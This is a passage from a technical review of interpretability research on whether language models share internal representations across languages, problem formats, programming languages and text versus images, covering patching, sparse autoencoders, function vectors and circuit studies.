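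In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) attributed part of this improvement to changes that raise the accuracy score without making the model a better translator. They repeated the experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 256 pairs of nouns, and had native speakers label the answers. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model sometimes translated it as "avocado", but with an averaged concept it produced "attorney", the sense shared by the other languages' words. The model also copied the French word "tour" unchanged into English, but produced "tower" with the averaged concept.

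The main finding holds despite this criticism, because the averaged vector still produced the right concept in a language that was not included in the average. Körner and colleagues also found that, for most language pairs, patched translations were at least as accurate as ordinary ones from early training checkpoints onwards. However, both studies used only simple nouns. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

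### Three grammatical constructions in 15 languages

Boguraev and colleagues ran the largest test of whether grammar transfers in this way. They used distributed alignment search to learn directions in one language and applied them to all the others. Not every language has every construction, so the number of languages varies from one construction to another.

| Construction | English example | Languages | Effect of distance on transfer |
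|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet → is / are | 12 | −0.43 to −0.58 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because → he / she | 13 | −0.32 to −0.50 |
| Filler-gap | I know that / what she saw → the / . | 7 | −0.54 to −1.04 |

In the filler-gap construction, "I know that she saw" needs an object, so a word like "the" should come next. In "I know what she saw", "what" is already the object, so the sentence can end.

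Boguraev and colleagues studied two models trained to be multilingual, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and two sizes of Llama 3.2. For each model and language, they learned a separate direction at every layer and at several positions in the sentence. They then tested each direction on 100 new counterfactual pairs per language and compared the best layer at each position.

Directions transferred across languages in all four models and all three constructions. At every position compared, transfer was significantly higher than in the controls with ungrammatical answers and unrelated constructions.

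Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The last column of the table gives the change in transfer score that a regression predicts when the syntactic distance between two languages increases by one standard deviation. Each range covers the three positions tested in each construction. All nine estimates are negative and highly significant. Language family predicted transfer less reliably, since transfer within a family was higher than transfer in general at only some positions in some models.

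Syntactic distance may be a proxy for other factors, because languages with similar syntax in this sample also tend to share tokens and related words. Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these factors. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

The researchers had expected smaller models to share more, since reusing parameters is more useful when a model has fewer of them. Model size had no significant effect of its own at any of the nine positions, but at three positions, distance reduced transfer slightly more in the larger models. This is a weak test of size because the four models range only from about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and also differ in training data.

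The amount of training data in a language did not consistently predict how well directions transferred to and from it. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data, some languages acted as hubs: their directions worked well in other languages, and they responded well to directions from other languages. A language's syntactic closeness to all the others correlated with its hub score at 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the construction. The number of training documents correlated with hub score at about 0.2 for number agreement and filler-gap, but at 0.72 for gender. These correlations are only suggestive because each construction covered just 7 to 13 languages.

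### Grammar or translated words?

The sentences in different languages were close translations, which allows another explanation. A direction learned from "the man is" and "the men are" might encode the words "is" and "are" and their translations, rather than grammatical number. It would then still switch Italian "è" to "sono". This is plausible because multilingual models do learn which words translate each other.

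To test whether a direction only matched the original words, Boguraev and colleagues ran a control with new grammatical answers. For number agreement, they replaced "is/are" with "has/have" and made equivalent changes in the other languages. A direction that only matched the original words should fail in this control.

The directions for number agreement passed because transfer to the new answers was significantly higher than both controls. The filler-gap results were weaker. Transfer was higher than the unrelated-construction control, but in most comparisons it was not significantly higher than transfer to ungrammatical answers. Pronoun gender could not be tested this way because no other pair of words could reliably replace "he" and "she" across the languages.

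Boguraev and colleagues also argue that word matching would not produce the decline with syntactic distance. This argument is less convincing, because languages with similar syntax also share more related words and tokens. That overlap could make their translations easier to match, so word matching might produce a similar decline. The new-answer test is therefore the best evidence for a grammatical direction, but its results are strong for only one construction.

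Even when a direction found in one language works in another, it controls only one variable and does not show the whole mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a singular, a plural, and a dual form for exactly two things. An English direction for grammatical number might work less well in Arabic because of the extra category, but the experiment would not show how the model handles the dual.

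### Shared features

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *v* is a direction called a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. Most values of *f* are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

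In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as past tense or plural number from that layer in up to 23 languages. For each property and language, they found the 32 features with the most influence on the classifier. The overlap between languages reached 50% for some properties, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

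When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. But a classifier can use information that the model does not use, and they noticed that some features with a strong effect on the classifiers had little effect on the text the model generated.

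They therefore changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often switched the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. But they had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language, often to values far above those that occur naturally, and some translations turned into nonsense.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a whole computation across languages and published the work in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the model's MLP blocks. Its features read from one layer and write to later ones. The transcoder let the researchers graph which features influence which. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and then changed three parts of the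 computation separately.

- **The operation.** Replacing the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **The word.** Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot".
- **The language.** Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer.

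The synonym and heat features were taken from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model can use the same representation of the task in all three languages, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their natural strength.

The sharing is less complete when measured by counting features. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three. Part of the computation also changes where attention heads attend, which the researchers' method could not trace.

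Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured sharing in every layer of models they had trained themselves on five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread across languages. If *p* is the share of a feature's activity that occurs in a given language, the score is

−Σ *p* log *p* / log 5

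A feature active only in German scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in only two languages scores log 2 / log 5 = 0.43.

In their 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. A feature in an early layer might help assemble an Arabic word from its fragments, while middle-layer features respond to the word's meaning in any language. Late features help choose a word in the right language. When the researchers switched off the late features for one language and switched on those for another, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but the model usually needed further adjustment to produce exactly the right word. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

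### Are the features real?

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights, a problem that a learned direction tested on new data avoids. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only those weights. Two autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to break up a model's activity, not a list of the parts the model uses. Boguraev and colleagues cite this instability as a reason for using distributed alignment search instead, and add that autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features even in untrained models.

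The objection is stronger against results that depend on the number of features than against the interventions. Figures such as 20 of 27 or an overlap of 50% might be quite different with another dictionary. But if heat features taken from an English prompt make the model give the opposite of "hot" in Chinese, their directions have that effect whether or not a second autoencoder would find them.

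The text used to train the dictionary matters too. Brinkmann and colleagues used mostly English text. A dictionary with few features for Finnish may represent Finnish sentences with features learned from English, which would exaggerate how much the languages share. They checked that their autoencoders could reconstruct activity in other languages, but this doesn't entirely rule out the problem. To avoid it, Harrasse and colleagues trained theirs on equal amounts of text in each language.

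### Is the internal language English?

If models process meaning in a common form, that form might be English. The idea became prominent with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama-2. When the prompt was in another language, the middle-layer vectors often decoded to an English word before the correct word appeared. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports a similar case in Llama-3.1-70B, where "vegetables" appears inside the model before it writes the Dutch "groenten". The paper also found that steering a model towards a topic worked better with directions taken from English text, even when the output was in another language.

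A model could produce these results by translating everything into English words, or by using shared concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* favours the second explanation. The averaging experiment cannot distinguish between them. If Llama internally translated the German, Spanish and Russian words for "book" into English, the average of their representations would still be a clean representation of "book", and the model could translate it into Chinese.

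Harrasse and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and it developed the same shared middle layers. A model therefore does not need English to develop these layers, though one trained mostly on English could still rely on English. In their other models, the language-specific features overlapped more with English ones when more of the training data was in English.

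Körner and colleagues tested whether English is the model's internal language. They patched in a concept either from a prompt that copied an English word or from an average over many language pairs without English. If English were the internal language, the English patch should work better. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English patch worked no better than the average and sometimes worse. The comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging over many prompts reduces noise.

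The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English, because it can only describe a vector by the nearest output words. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that ignores output words and instead finds the language whose typical internal activity a vector most resembles. On the same vectors, the logit lens gave English much more weight. With Llama-3.1, it still showed a strong English signal in layers where the other method already pointed to the language of the prompt. The two methods rarely agreed on the main language at any stage of training. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results don't show which method is closer to what the model does.

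Anthropic's antonym study helps explain how both sides could be partly right. The shared features it found for "large" connect more directly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depend more on extra features for saying the word in that language. On this account, the model processes the meaning in a shared form and defaults to English when choosing a word. The logit lens would then show English words even if the model never translated anything into English. This is the best explanation of the evidence so far, although the detailed tracing comes from a few short prompts in one model.

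A form of meaning shared between languages need not be neutral between them. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. In 32 comparisons, the second language changed how the model arranged English concepts, such as "wedding dress", relative to one another. The changes were larger than the differences between English-only training runs, and their direction could depend on which second language the model had learned.

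## Does the format of a problem change how a model solves it?

Changing the format of a problem can sharply lower a model's accuracy even when the language stays the same. A model that adds 44 and 22 correctly may fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two", and a model that finds opposites when given examples may fail when given an instruction. Research so far suggests that a model uses some of the same components across formats, and that it often fails when it uses those components too weakly. But how much overlap researchers find depends heavily on what they count as the mechanism.

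### Sums in digits and in words

The most direct evidence comes from the arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues. They tested 13 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers, and half of the problems need a carry. Every prompt began with one solved example in the same format.

To score neurons by flipping plus and minus, the researchers needed two answers to compare. Normally these would be the correct answers, such as 66 for 44 + 22 and 22 for 44 − 22. That works badly when the model is usually wrong. If it answers "sixty-four" to the addition and "thirty" to the subtraction, the neurons that favour "sixty-six" over "twenty-two" may have little to do with how it reached either answer.

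De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers. If *x* is the original prompt, *x*′ the flipped one, and *y* and *y*′ the model's answers to them, then its preference when reading a prompt *z* is

*m*(*z*) = log P(*y* | *z*) − log P(*y*′ | *z*)

They rescale this like a recovery score, to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one, so that it can be compared between formats. The method finds the neurons behind the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. It cannot use problems where the model gives the same answer to both versions.

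| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The digit circuit's overlaps with the English, Spanish and Italian circuits are all low but well above chance. In every model, the overlap was largest for English, then Spanish, then Italian. Accuracy followed the same order, apart from possible ties. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in words, at least in English and Spanish.

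With only 13 models, the last column is weak evidence that overlap itself matters. More or better training might raise both overlap and accuracy for separate reasons. De Varda and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing problems within a single model. They used loading, which measures how much each word problem relies on the digit circuit. Problems that the model solved had higher loadings than problems it failed. The correlation between loading and success was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

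Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also patched the digit circuit directly. They ran the flipped word problem with the digit-circuit neurons set to their values from the original. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. This relationship held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format and was significant in 32. It was much stronger than for random neurons.

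### Failure is easier to predict than success

When a word problem had a low loading on the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. At higher loadings, accuracy rose but the result was harder to predict. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model will almost certainly fail if it doesn't engage the digit circuit, but that engaging it isn't always enough. The model might still misread "forty-four", for example, or add correctly and then produce the wrong number word.

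Part of this asymmetry arises because the models rarely solve problems written in words. In Italian, always predicting failure would be correct about 93% of the time for the median model. Loading still adds information, because it separates solved problems from failed ones within the same model and format.

However, Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about its next token predicted its accuracy better than loading did. Loading explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as uncertainty did in English (11.0% against 11.9%), but much less in Spanish (5.3% against 20.4%) and Italian (6.0% against 11.1%). Loading did at least as well as two classifiers trained on digit problems to predict mistakes.

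### Does low accuracy explain the low overlap?

The digit circuit was derived mostly from correct answers and the word circuits mostly from wrong ones, so the digit circuit might predict success simply because it is a circuit for getting sums right.

To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues generated 20,000 new problems and, for each of the four formats, selected 1,600 that the model answered correctly and 400 that it answered incorrectly, so accuracy was 80% in every format. They found a circuit in each format and used it to predict accuracy in every format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.38 when the digit circuit predicted accuracy in words, and 0.26 to 0.28 when the word circuits predicted accuracy in digits. So the digit circuit has no special status once accuracy is equal, as one would expect if the model uses a common arithmetic circuit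 to different degrees in all four formats.

Correct answers matter for finding the digit circuit. A circuit found on the 1,600 problems answered correctly predicted accuracy in English with a correlation of 0.38, but one found on the 400 answered incorrectly had a correlation of −0.05. Some of that drop could be noise, since the second circuit came from a quarter as many problems.

The balanced samples support the predictions for individual problems, but the researchers did not recalculate overlap on them, so the overlap figures remain ambiguous. An overlap of 0.069 in Italian could mean that the model uses mostly different neurons to do sums in Italian, or that wrong answers come from different neurons than right answers do, whatever the format. Comparing circuits found only on correct answers would help separate these explanations.

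### Repairing failed sums

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* makes that kind of comparison for sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. It uses three Llama models and searches for neurons only on problems that each model solves. Format affects accuracy here too. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplication problems when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

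The researchers selected the later-layer neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. They then looked for calculations that the model got right in another format but wrong in symbols, and copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the values of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

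The paper concludes that the model uses one circuit for all three formats, and that failures come from that circuit being in the wrong state. The repairs don't fully establish this, because the patch may supply the answer itself. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier can read the answer from the residual stream from layer 19 onwards, and the patch covers neurons from layer 16 to the last layer. The patch could therefore work even if each format had its own addition circuit.

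What the shared neurons respond to is better evidence that they do similar work in each format than the fact that they are shared. Earlier work found that language models do arithmetic with many small heuristics. One neuron might become active when the result lies in a certain range, and another when the result has a certain remainder. The researchers classified each shared neuron separately in each format. A neuron can belong to several classes, and its classes in two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. Only 31% of neurons had exactly the same classes in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 54%. Many of the shared neurons therefore seem to do similar work in each format.

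These experiments leave the attention heads and the earlier layers unchanged. According to the paper, Mamidanna and others found in 2025 that a small set of attention connections carries the numbers to the last position in direct arithmetic but is not enough for word problems or code. Together, the results suggest that the format changes how the model gets the numbers to the calculation more than it changes the calculation itself.

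### Function vectors

A prompt can also specify the same task with examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", or with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:". The answer is "Cairo" either way, but with examples the model has to infer the task.

Researchers often use function vectors, which Eric Todd and others introduced in 2024, to study how a model represents such a task. A function vector is a single vector that makes the model perform a task when researchers add it to the residual stream. They build one in four steps.

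1. They run the model on many prompts with correct examples and average each attention head's output at the last position.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples ("Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo"), so the prompts no longer show the task.
3. In the shuffled prompts, they replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. They choose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, often 20 of them, and add up those heads' averages for one task.

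If ā(*h*) is the average output of head *h* for a task, the function vector is

*v* = Σ ā(*h*), over the chosen heads

If the prompt is only "Egypt:", adding the country-to-capital vector to the model's activations should make it answer "Cairo", even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals.

### Examples and instructions use mostly different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from instructions as well. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text unrelated to the task: random tokens of similar probability, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They used about 50 datasets and several small Llama and OLMo models.

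The instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models on prompts that contained only the query. But they came mostly from different heads than the other style's vectors. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects for each style, the two styles shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would have about 0.4 heads in common on average (20 × 20 / 1,024), so four is about ten times the overlap expected by chance.

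Davidson and colleagues also tried taking the heads from one prompt style and their average outputs from the other. Both combinations did worse than ordinary function vectors, but in most cases heads found with instructions lost less accuracy when given outputs from examples than heads found with examples did when given outputs from instructions. This suggests that the heads that matter for instructions play a minor part when the model learns from examples, and that the heads that matter for examples are less useful for instructions.

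Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

The two searches may also find different heads partly because their counterfactuals differ. Shuffled examples still look like a list of questions and answers, while replacing an instruction with random text removes any sign of a task. Davidson and colleagues found similar top heads with all three replacements for instructions, but none of these is closely equivalent to shuffling. They also point out that function vectors did not reveal a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists.

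### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a common representation by using the logit lens to convert each attention head's output into the words it most promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". It does the same after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no word for city. When the task is to name the company behind a product, the same head promotes "companies".

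Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For each of 17 tasks, they listed words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head counts if at least one of its top ten words matches the task's list on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. They searched separately in prompts with examples and prompts with instructions, using only those that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for both styles.

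This criterion is loose, and an instruction often contains the words on the list. A head that just copies "city" from the instruction could meet the criterion on instruction prompts. Copying cannot explain why the same head promotes "cities" after examples that never mention the word, so the heads shared by both prompt styles are more convincing than those found with instructions alone.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style, scaled the averages up, and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from example prompts and from instruction prompts had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not produce the same improvement. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks other parts of the model must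 account for most of the performance.

Other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, promote the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads promoted the correct answer. This suggests that one group of heads indicates what kind of answer is needed and another group finds it.

The lexical task heads also help explain why wording matters. The model could be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another when asked for the opposites of the same words. Successful prompts activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than unsuccessful ones. Adding examples generally increased both the heads' activity and accuracy, and patching in amplified activity from successful prompts corrected some failures. As with arithmetic, the model can fail because it uses a shared mechanism too weakly,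 not because it lacks one.

### How both results can hold

The findings of four shared heads out of 20 and 73% shared heads are compatible because the two studies select heads differently. Davidson and colleagues choose the heads that most increase the probability of the correct answer when patched one at a time. Yang and colleagues choose heads by the words they promote, regardless of their effect on that probability. Yang and colleagues also compared their heads with the 20 heads that make up function vectors in the same model and found little overlap.

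Three invented heads show how one model could produce both results.

| Head | Names the task, with examples | Names the task, with an instruction | Effect on the answer, with examples | Effect on the answer, with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | No | No | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| C | No | No | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Whether prompts with examples and prompts with instructions use the same heads depends on how the heads are chosen. A search for heads that name the task finds only head A for both styles, but a search for the head with the largest effect finds head B with examples and head C with instructions.

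Lexical task heads can matter as a group even if each has a small effect. Yang and colleagues patched them together and amplified their outputs, while the search for function-vector heads patches one head at a time at its normal strength. That search could therefore miss a set of many weak heads that would show an effect under Yang and colleagues' method.

Neither study therefore shows that the task representation as a whole is shared or separate. The evidence is consistent with a network that uses different heads to identify the task under each prompting style but some of the same heads to describe it.

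### From open-ended questions to multiple choice

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a function vector stays the same when only the question format changes. They used two Llama and two Qwen models and seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect. They wrote example-based prompts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

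Function vectors reflected the format of a prompt much more than the relation it tested. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors for different relations within one format were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The same grouping appeared when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word from the list instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain it.

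The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation rather than the format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the prompts shared a relation. They added up the outputs of the best heads to get a "concept vector". In all four models, none of the top five concept heads was among the top five function-vector heads. Concept vectors varied less with format than function vectors did, but this is partly because the researchers chose the concept heads for that property.

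A steering experiment tests this more independently. The prompts mixed English antonyms with English-to-French translations, so either task could come next. Given "salty", the model normally preferred the French translation. The researchers added antonym vectors built from each format and recorded which token gained the most probability.

| Format the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
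|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors carried over the language and layout of their original prompts, while the concept vectors had a similar effect across languages and layouts. But the concept vectors were generally weaker, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a task already present in the prompt but not to introduce one.

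Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that any more abstract representation in them is not accessible in the same way across formats. Low cosine similarity alone doesn't show this. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Each vector then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and the similarities are

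same relation, different formats: 1 / 10 = 0.1

different relations, same format: 9 / 10 = 0.9

These numbers look similar to the reported ones, even though the relation part is identical in every format. Subtracting each format's average vector before making the comparison would help show whether such a part exists.

The format of a problem may change how a model solves it. In their own patching experiment, the researchers copied head outputs from one format into another and largely found the usual function-vector heads again, but none of the top concept heads. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct answer in open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23, even though the two formats' vectors are nearly perpendicular. In the other direction, the effect was at most 0.02. Multiple choice also requires the model to compare the options and pick a letter, and an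 output from an open-ended prompt may not help with either.

### The same construct in two programming languages

Programming languages make good matched pairs because they have fixed grammars and share many constructs. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared seven constructs, including loops, branches and function definitions, across Python and Rust in two models trained on code. For each construct, Wilam kept the neurons that were active on every prompt that used it. To exclude neurons that respond only to a word like "for", Wilam then removed those that were also active when the construct's keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment.

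Sharing here is the number of neurons common to both languages divided by the size of the smaller set, which gives higher values than overlap. It averaged 0.39 in DeepSeek-Coder and 0.20 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Loops shared the most in both models (0.53 and 0.34) and function definitions the least (0.15 and 0.04). The difference between the models is hard to interpret because Wilam counted a neuron as active when it exceeded the same fixed value in both, and typical activity may differ between them. Wilam also judged sharing against a fixed threshold of 10%. A better baseline would be the sharing between unrelated constructs, such as a Python loop and a Rust import.

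Removing some of these neurons had the expected effect on Qwen's predictions for four of seven Python constructs, with two marginal results and one failure. Wilam did not run this test in Rust, so it is not known whether the shared neurons have the same function in both languages.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling the 1% of neurons that were active most evenly across programming languages reduced the model's success at writing code to zero in several languages. The model clearly needs these neurons to write code, but it may need them to produce any sensible text, so this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism for programming.

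Lexical task heads can control which programming language a model writes. Yang and colleagues found heads that promote words such as "Python" and "JavaScript", and strengthened the Python heads while the model was completing JavaScript functions. At a moderate strength, the model wrote Python 90% of the time, but at a higher strength it only repeated the word "Python". These heads seem to select the form of the answer rather than the method of solving the problem.

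*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) provides the clearest case of a shared task mechanism. The task is to predict a variable's type, such as whether it holds text or a number. The researchers used either Python or TypeScript to build steering vectors that correct wrong predictions in StarCoderBase-1B, and vectors from one language worked nearly as well in the other. A vector that only promoted a particular type name would not transfer so easily, because the text type is "str" in Python and "string" in TypeScript. But the two languages handle types in similar ways, so this is an easier test than Python and Rust would be.

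## What differs when the same task comes as an image instead of text?

Digits, number words and code all reach a model as text tokens, while a picture reaches it as vectors from an image encoder. In the most detailed comparison of the two, Nikankin and colleagues found that vision-language models use mostly different components for the text and picture versions of the same problem. The components that process the question and produce the answer can still replace their counterparts in the other version, but the components that process the text or picture itself cannot.

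### Five tasks as text and as pictures

Each task has a text version and a picture version. The last three columns give accuracy on text, then on pictures.

| Task | Text version | Picture version | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Seven words, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | Generated image of objects | 79%, 71% | 49%, 66% | 89%, 73% |
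| Arithmetic | Calculation with two two-digit numbers | The calculation in black on white | 99%, 68% | 26%, 23% | 99%, 88% |
| Spatial ordering | Colours of four objects, listed from left to right | Scene with four coloured objects | 87%, 74% | 77%, 81% | 76%, 46% |
| Factual recall | Name of an athlete, musician or landmark | Photograph | 74%, 68% | 83%, 45% | 81%, 67% |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene, cut off after 20 tokens | Image generated from the description | 97%, 93% | 98%, 70% | 99%, 93% |

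The question is almost the same in both versions, for example "What sport does this athlete play?", and the model has to answer with one word or number. Models were more accurate on the text version in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with counting and spatial ordering in Pixtral as the exceptions.

Qwen2-VL's language model was first trained on text alone, while Gemma 3's training included images from the start. Separate circuits in Gemma therefore can't be just a side effect of adding images to a finished text model.

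Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects, so the researchers checked every counting image by hand. They also removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a basketball. But the text and image prompts do not match one to one. Factual recall used 1,265 photographs and at most 454 names, because each name had to be a fixed number of tokens long. The text and image circuits for this task were therefore found using partly different people and places.

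### Matching words with image patches

Nikankin and colleagues' circuits are tied to particular positions, so comparing them requires matching positions within each part of the prompt: the data, the question and the last position, where the model produces its answer.

The question and the last position are easy to match because both versions use nearly the same words there. Image prompts contain some extra special tokens, so the researchers calculated overlap twice, once with the text positions mapped onto the image prompt and once the other way round, and averaged the results.

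The data positions have no such mapping. A banana may cover several image patches, and one patch may contain parts of two objects, so no patch corresponds to the word "banana". The researchers therefore ignored position within the data. A head in the text circuit at the third word counts as shared if the picture circuit has the same head at any patch. When they swapped the data parts, they kept each borrowed component active at every data position.

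| Part of the prompt | Average normalised overlap | Effect of swapping this part between the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Faithfulness stays high |
| Answer | 38% | Faithfulness stays high |

The low figure for the question is surprising, because the model is processing the same words in both versions.

The successful swaps suggest that the 12% overlap reflects redundancy rather than two learned ways of processing a question. Suppose two attention heads can each carry the word "bananas" from the question to the last position. If one head contributes slightly more on text and the other slightly more on pictures, the search may keep a different head for each format. The two circuits then don't overlap here, even though either head works in both. GPT-2 small's backup heads for copying names are a known example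 of such redundancy.

The search method makes this outcome more likely, because it stops once a circuit is faithful enough, so it can leave out a head that would also have worked.

### Putting late image representations back into earlier layers

Since the circuits differ mainly at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors there. For each image vector, they found the most similar vector in the text version at the same layer. The average similarity rose with depth, but slowly in much of the network. By the time the image vectors resembled the text vectors, the model had already moved much of the information from the data positions to later ones.

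If the delay causes errors, supplying the late vectors sooner should help. The researchers tested this with back-patching, which runs the model twice on the same image prompt.

1. In the first run, they save the vectors at all image positions in a later layer.
2. In the second run, they overwrite the vectors at those positions in an earlier layer with the saved ones, and the model continues from there.

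For arithmetic in Gemma, for example, moving vectors from layer 32 to layer 5 worked best. The method involves no training and uses nothing from the text version.

Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that case the average gain would be about 3.7 points. On factual recall, the three models gained only 1.5 points on average, although their average gap was 19 points. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

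The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best result for each model and task, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Repeating the patch lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. They attribute this drop to the vectors becoming less and less like those the model normally produces.

Back-patching also sends the image vectors through some layers twice, and this extra processing alone might explain the gains. To check, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts in the same way. Text gained less than images in about 79% of cases, which they take as support for their explanation.

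This control leaves room for doubt. Qwen and Gemma already solve 99% of the text sums, so extra processing could hardly improve them. For factual recall in the same two models, text gained more than images in over half of the cases. Later image vectors are also both more like text and more fully processed, and the control can't separate these two changes.

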